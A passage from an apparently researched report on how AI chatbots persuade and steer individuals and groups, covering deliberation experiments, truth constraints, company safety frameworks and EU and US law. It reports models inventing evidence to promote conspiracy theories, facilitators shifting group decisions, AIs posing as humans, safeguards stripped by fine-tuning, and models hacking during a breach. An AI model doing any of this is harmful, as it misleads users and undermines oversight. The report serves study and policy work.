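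With the model dissenting, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Juniors felt slightly safer speaking up (4.08, compared with 3.67), but this difference could be due to chance. The study had 12 groups, so it is only weak evidence that people can tolerate an artificial dissenter. It did not measure whether the decisions got better, so it does not show that one protects groups from error.

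However, in the three-person chats that Yan and colleagues studied, a contrarian AI that posed as a human made people feel less safe speaking up. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that when people took advice from several AIs at once, a single dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to follow the majority but did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

A devil's advocate also attacks right answers as readily as wrong ones, so a group that is usually right will mostly hear arguments against right answers. Directing the dissent at an AI's advice may be more useful. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a model could argue against either an AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. According to Lee and colleagues, such agents have been good at criticising AI output but have struggled to counter a group's prevailing view.

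### Preparing people before they meet

People can also examine their own reasoning before a discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

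Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered nearly the same questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

Discussions scored 0.31 SD higher after the chatbot than after the video on an index of how well people justify their views, respect others and look for common ground. The written exercise did not clearly improve discussions. A language model scored the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand.

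The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members all started on the same side, which suggests that this kind of preparation would help least if a misleading model had already persuaded everyone of the same view. Li and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so better arguments may not have led to better decisions.

They also checked whether the chatbot had steered people. They recorded opinions three times and found that 30% of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy during the preparation, compared with 23% of those who did the written exercise and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, however, opinions in all three conditions had moved about equally far and in the same direction. This is reassuring about a chatbot instructed to be neutral, but a biased one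 would have had seven minutes alone with each member just before the meeting, nearly as long as the average conversation in the UK persuasion study.

De Jong and colleagues propose a different kind of preparation that uses confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. It has three steps:

1. Each person develops their own ideas without a model.
2. A model helps them express and support those ideas, without changing their position.
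3. The model raises likely objections, so that they can refine their case before the group hears it.

The order matters because members who consult a model first may all come to the discussion with the same framing. De Jong and colleagues would have members, rather than a model, raise challenges during the discussion, because a model has no stake in the outcome and people may defer to it.

They have not tested the proposal. The second step could make a false belief more persuasive, since the model supports whatever position the person already holds. Li and colleagues' results also give some reason for caution about working alone, because their written exercise left people with more extreme opinions than the video did and did not improve their discussions.

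### Balanced briefings and expert witnesses

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public study an issue over several days, hear from experts and vote on recommendations. The organisers usually select them by lot, so that they resemble the wider population. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Both designs give all members the same evidence, so the decision depends less on what each person happened to read or ask a chatbot.

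Hidden profile research supports this approach. Alsobay and colleagues cite a review of 24 studies in which groups were much more likely to choose the right option when every member had all the information from the start. A real policy question has no complete list of facts, though, so somebody has to decide what goes into the briefing.

That choice may matter more than the discussion that follows. Li and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, who found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. If the briefing is accurate, most of the useful learning may happen before the debate starts. If it is slanted, perhaps because an organiser asked a biased model to draft it, everyone starts the debate misled in the same way.

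Having people from opposing sides review the briefing would reduce this risk, and members who can question rival experts have another chance to learn what it left out. These safeguards take time and money, which is one reason few ordinary committees use them. An assembly that meets over several weekends also can't control what its members ask a chatbot at home, but it could encourage them to bring the answers back and ask the experts about them.

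### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have a language model find agreement in a group is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can make decisions legitimate. Participants give their opinions, and one language model drafts possible group statements. A second model predicts how strongly people would endorse each draft, and the system looks for one likely to win broad agreement. Participants criticise the result, and the system revises it.

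According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards and approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. The first statements weighted views by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

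Critics question the value of this agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the tests can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an objection by a scholar named Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. For a group that a model has misled, the more practical problem is that predicted approval doesn't measure whether a statement is true. If all the participants believed the same false figure, a statement that repeated it could be very popular.

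Ordinary language models may also represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. If only one member of a group spots a misleading claim, a summary that drops rare views could leave out the correction.

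Later systems are designed to preserve disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which has people vote on one another's statements and maps the clusters of opinion. The paper also cites a method that selects several statements instead of one and guarantees that they represent the range of opinions proportionally.

### When the facilitator steers the group

A model that summarises a discussion or decides who should speak next has many chances to influence the result, even if nobody intended it to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues measured this influence in two studies with 879 people (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026). Groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide money between charities, and their answers determined how the researchers split a real donation of $7,200.

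In the larger study, each group held three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as premature agreement. Neither facilitator clearly increased agreement, but most groups agreed closely without help, leaving little room for improvement. The summarising facilitator reduced the share of money going to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, by 3.8 percentage points, and the problem-seeking one reduced it by 5.5 points. This analysis was exploratory, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

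The researchers had not asked the models to favour any charity. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that the facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, sometimes an unusual one, which made it seem more official and gave the others a number to start from. An operator could deliberately steer a group by choosing which proposals the facilitator repeats, without having it say anything false.

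Facilitators can also dominate a discussion by writing far more than the participants. In the smaller study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but the number of messages from each member was no more equal than before. Parisi and colleagues warn that people trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the facilitators were shifting the money. Satisfaction surveys would therefore not reveal the problem.

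Organisers have several ways to check a facilitator, although none of them is a complete safeguard:

- **Compare the decisions.** An organisation that runs many discussions can hold some of them, chosen at random, without a facilitator and see whether the decisions differ. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations by comparing each charity's share in discussions with and without a facilitator. A committee with only one decision to make can't do this, but it can compare its members' private answers from before and after.
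- **Restrict the role.** Córdova and colleagues told their model not to invent ratings or claim that some criteria mattered more than others. Such limits rule out open advocacy, but the charity facilitators had no preferred option either and still changed the outcome.
- **Repeat the summary.** *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that models' summaries can depend on the order in which they receive people's comments. Organisers can shuffle the comments, run the summary again with a different company's model, and ask the members in the minority whether it represents them fairly.
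- **Keep its messages public.** In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, a facilitator that messaged each member privately worked as well as one that addressed the whole group, but participants liked the public version more. It is also easier to check, because members can correct a message that they can all see.

Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to Alsobay and colleagues. A human facilitator could steer a group too, but the same model can run thousands of meetings, so a small bias could push all of them in the same direction.

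### What a direct test would need

To test which designs protect against a misleading model, researchers could randomly assign groups to different discussion rules and give some groups a model that argues for a wrong answer. The model could be a private adviser to every member, a participant in the chat or the facilitator, since a design that works against a model in one role may fail against it in another. Splitting people into small separate groups, for example, should limit the influence of a model that joins one group, but not of a model that everyone consults. The researchers would also need groups that use an honest model under the same rules, to check that a design doesn't make people ignore good advice too.

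Such an experiment would take hundreds of live groups, and Shao's results suggest that replacing the people with language models would be misleading. He gave each simulated member a real participant's first answer to the card puzzle, then had the members discuss the puzzle in groups. In the 45 groups where every real member had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on the model's settings. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a familiar answer, 74% of the simulated groups in one setting agreed on a wrong answer. Simulated members give in to one another far more easily than people do, so they are a poor test of rules meant to help people hold out against a shared mistake.

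## What can developers and lawmakers do?

Developers can train or instruct a model to be truthful, which protects people without requiring them to notice anything. In one experiment, telling a model to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about 60%. But someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out such safeguards. The main laws in Europe and the United States mostly require disclosure or ban only manipulation that is likely to cause serious harm, so they would allow many misleading chatbots.

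### An instruction to be truthful

Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint in the third of their four conspiracy experiments, which had 818 participants. They used standard GPT-4o, as in their second experiment, but told both the bunking and the debunking chatbot to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Free to invent evidence | Accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|
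| Change in belief after bunking | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief after debunking | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when bunking | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Clearly false claims when debunking | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The constraint greatly weakened bunking, while the small drop in debunking could be due to chance. A good warning should produce this pattern. The two columns come from separately recruited samples, but within the third experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to bunking or debunking, and debunking was clearly more effective.

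A truth constraint can work only if the model can tell fairly well which claims are true. The fall in false claims suggests that GPT-4o could. The wording of the constraint also matters. In the UK study of 707 political issues, telling a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts made it less accurate. Those instructions encouraged the model to offer many facts but did not require them to be true.

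### Refusals and weaker arguments

Under the constraint, the model did not try to promote the theory in 14.8% of bunking conversations, up from about 3% without the constraint. It often started by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowered the average.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. If belief rose by *c* points in the other 85.2% of conversations, then

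0.852 × *c* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6, so *c* ≈ 7.9.

Bunking's effect fell by 7.3 points, from 11.9 to 4.6. Weaker arguments would account for about 4 of those points (11.9 to 7.9) and refusals for the other 3.3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, but on this estimate weaker arguments mattered about as much. The split is approximate because the model may have refused to promote the least plausible theories and kept arguing for the ones easiest to defend.

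A model can refuse to argue that the Moon landings were faked because they are well known to be real. It has less reason to refuse when a company asks it to recommend a product, so any protection there would have to come from making the model's arguments less persuasive.

### Misleading people with true facts

The constrained model could still mislead people with true statements. Even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

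Suppose a model has to argue that aircraft spray the public with chemicals, using only true statements. It could mention that the US Navy released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to test the city's vulnerability to attack, and that scientists have studied spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Neither fact is evidence that the trails behind airliners are anything other than condensation, but a reader who sees them together may still conclude that the theory is plausible.

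Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim, which a fact-checker can test, from the global truth of the conclusion. To test global truth, a developer would have to work out what a reader is likely to believe after the conversation and check whether that belief is accurate. This is much harder to automate than checking individual claims, especially when experts disagree about the conclusion.

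### A model that mostly refused

GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had a truth constraint, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. It promoted the theory in only 21.4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 94% for Grok 4 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Only 3.6% of the claims GPT-5.2 made under this instruction were false.

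This shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that the other companies had not done so, at least for this kind of request. All four have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories can still be persuasive on other topics. An earlier model in the same series, GPT-5, was highly persuasive about a minimum wage and immigration. There are good reasons to allow this. A student preparing for a debate may want the best case for one side, and a ban on all one-sided argument would also stop models from debunking false claims.

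### Safeguards that the operator can remove

Both kinds of safeguard depend on who controls the model. An operator who wants to mislead people will leave out an instruction to be truthful, so the developer has to build truthfulness into the model itself. Costello and colleagues describe their constraint as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop a determined operator.

Further training can remove even built-in safeguards, as it had in the version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues used in their first experiment. Anyone can download an open model and do this training on their own computers. The original developer then can't see the conversations, close the operator's account or withdraw the model.

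Open models are often less capable than the best commercial ones, but this may not give much protection, since researchers in the UK study made even a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on commercial models are still useful, because most people use those models as supplied, and many would-be manipulators will not bother to train their own.

### How companies test for manipulation

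Developers can test whether a model will try to manipulate people, and whether it succeeds. Testing whether it will try takes fewer resources. In the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which Costello and colleagues used to measure refusals, one model reads a conversation and judges whether another tried to persuade in the direction it was told to. Akbulut and colleagues list other automated tests, including PersuSafety, which checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks, and DarkBench, which looks for design tricks such as flattery and attempts to keep people talking.

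Automated tests can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, because it succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Simulated users are a poor substitute, because simulated group members gave way much more easily than real ones. Google DeepMind therefore ran its experiments on people, and used some of the results in its published safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Since the model's use of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, a company that ran only automated tests could misjudge the danger.

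Experiments with people are slow, while companies now release models every few months. Ethics rules also limit these experiments to low stakes, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms are still worth measuring because a small effect on each person could add up to a large one across a society.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of more than a dozen pages on harmful manipulation, including an assessment against the company's own threshold and testing by outsiders. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse, which has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, has none on manipulation.

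### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. To qualify for tracking under the new version, a risk must meet five criteria:

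- there is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm
- tests can measure the ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm was not already possible without advanced AI
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. Measurability is very unlikely to be the reason, since many experiments have measured persuasion. The last criterion is a more likely obstacle, because most of the change in attitudes fades within months and corrections can undo false beliefs. Severity is another, since a chatbot might decide a close election without causing any deaths. Whether persuasion belongs in the framework therefore depends largely on whether damage to elections and public debate should count as severe harm in its own right.

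OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. Such tracing can help expose a fake video, but it would do little about a chatbot's arguments, because labels that only name AI as the source don't make messages less persuasive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

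In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI no longer even listed persuasion among the risks needing more research, and that other companies' frameworks had never included it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because it considered the ability too poorly understood.

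Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that it would be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has reached it.

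Google recommends less protection against theft for a model capable of harmful manipulation than for one that could automate AI research. Its reasons are that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. The first reason is plausible, but there is still little evidence for the second, especially for groups. Google may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company did this, each could use the others to justify releasing its own model.

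OpenAI's published policies began covering harmful manipulation again in May 2026, for legal reasons. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the code, so the framework covers influence operations and election interference. But it sets risk levels for the other three risks and not for manipulation, and it relies more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

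Monitoring can catch some influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a supposed research institute in Israel. Its operators had hidden their Russian origins and filled its website with copied academic work. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people.

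This kind of monitoring suits covert operations that use a company's own service. It is less suited to an openly run chatbot that misleads its customers, and it does not work on open models run elsewhere. Tests before release can also reveal large differences between models, which monitoring would find only after people had been misled. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to do what rival models did readily.

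OpenAI may change its approach again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It decided to do so because of hacking by its models, not because of persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

### What the law covers

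The table shows how the main rules apply to three cases: a chatbot that argues one side accurately, one that misleads people, and an AI that joins a group while posing as a human. The first two are openly AI.

| Rule | Accurate persuader | Misleading chatbot | Covert group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Generally not covered | Banned if significant harm is likely | Banned if significant harm is likely |
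| EU duty to disclose AI | Must disclose that it is AI | Must disclose that it is AI | Breaks the rule |
| EU political advertising rules | Needs a label if it is a political advertisement | Needs a label if it is a political advertisement | Breaks the rule if it is an unlabelled political advertisement |
| California's bot law | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if it deceives people to make a sale or win votes in an election |
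| State laws on election deepfakes | Not covered | Covered only if it uses fake media of real people | Covered only if it uses fake media of real people |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that talked patients out of a necessary treatment could be covered. The chatbot that steered investors into a fund worth about 2% less probably would not be, although it misled many of them.

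The ban also covers harm to groups, so it could in principle apply to an AI that misled a committee. A regulator would still have to show that the AI changed the committee's decision and that the result was seriously harmful, which would be difficult after a discussion in which several people influenced one another.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule works best against a chatbot that poses as a human member of a group, because concealment is itself the breach and nobody has to prove harm. It adds little when everyone already recognises the chatbot as an AI. It also doesn't require the operator to reveal what the chatbot is trying to achieve, which is the information that made people more resistant to persuasion in experiments.

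Both articles also apply to open models. If an operator strips the safeguards from one, the developer can no longer control its use, but the law can still be enforced against the operator if investigators can identify and reach them.

**Political advertising in Europe.** Since October 2025, the EU has required political advertisements to carry a label and a notice identifying who paid for them. The rules cover messages from parties and candidates, and other messages designed to influence a vote or a law. They would probably apply to a party's campaign chatbot whether or not its claims were true, because they require openness, not accuracy. It is less clear how they would apply to a company whose general-purpose chatbot favoured one party without the company being paid for it.

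Naming the sponsor reveals more about the aim than an AI label does. The rules also limit the use of personal data for targeting advertisements. This protects privacy but may not make conversations much less persuasive, since personal data added little to persuasion in the UK study.

**American states.** California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. It would cover a bot that posed as a local voter and deceived people about a candidate, but not one that posed as a neighbour in an online discussion of a new car park, unless the question was on a ballot. An operator who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot complies with the law, even if its arguments are misleading.

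Other state laws have similar limits. Maine requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot isn't human when consumers might mistake it for one. California and New York have disclosure rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. None of these rules requires a chatbot's political arguments to be accurate.

More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually of candidates. A chatbot that argues in text doesn't create these, so the laws would not apply to most of the conversations in the persuasion experiments. Extending them to false arguments would be difficult under the First Amendment, which protects much false political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment.

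Lawmakers have more freedom to require disclosure than to police political arguments. A rule that made operators state a chatbot's sponsor and persuasive aim would fit the evidence better than one that required only an AI label. But it would apply to accurate chatbots as well as misleading ones, and might make people resist both.
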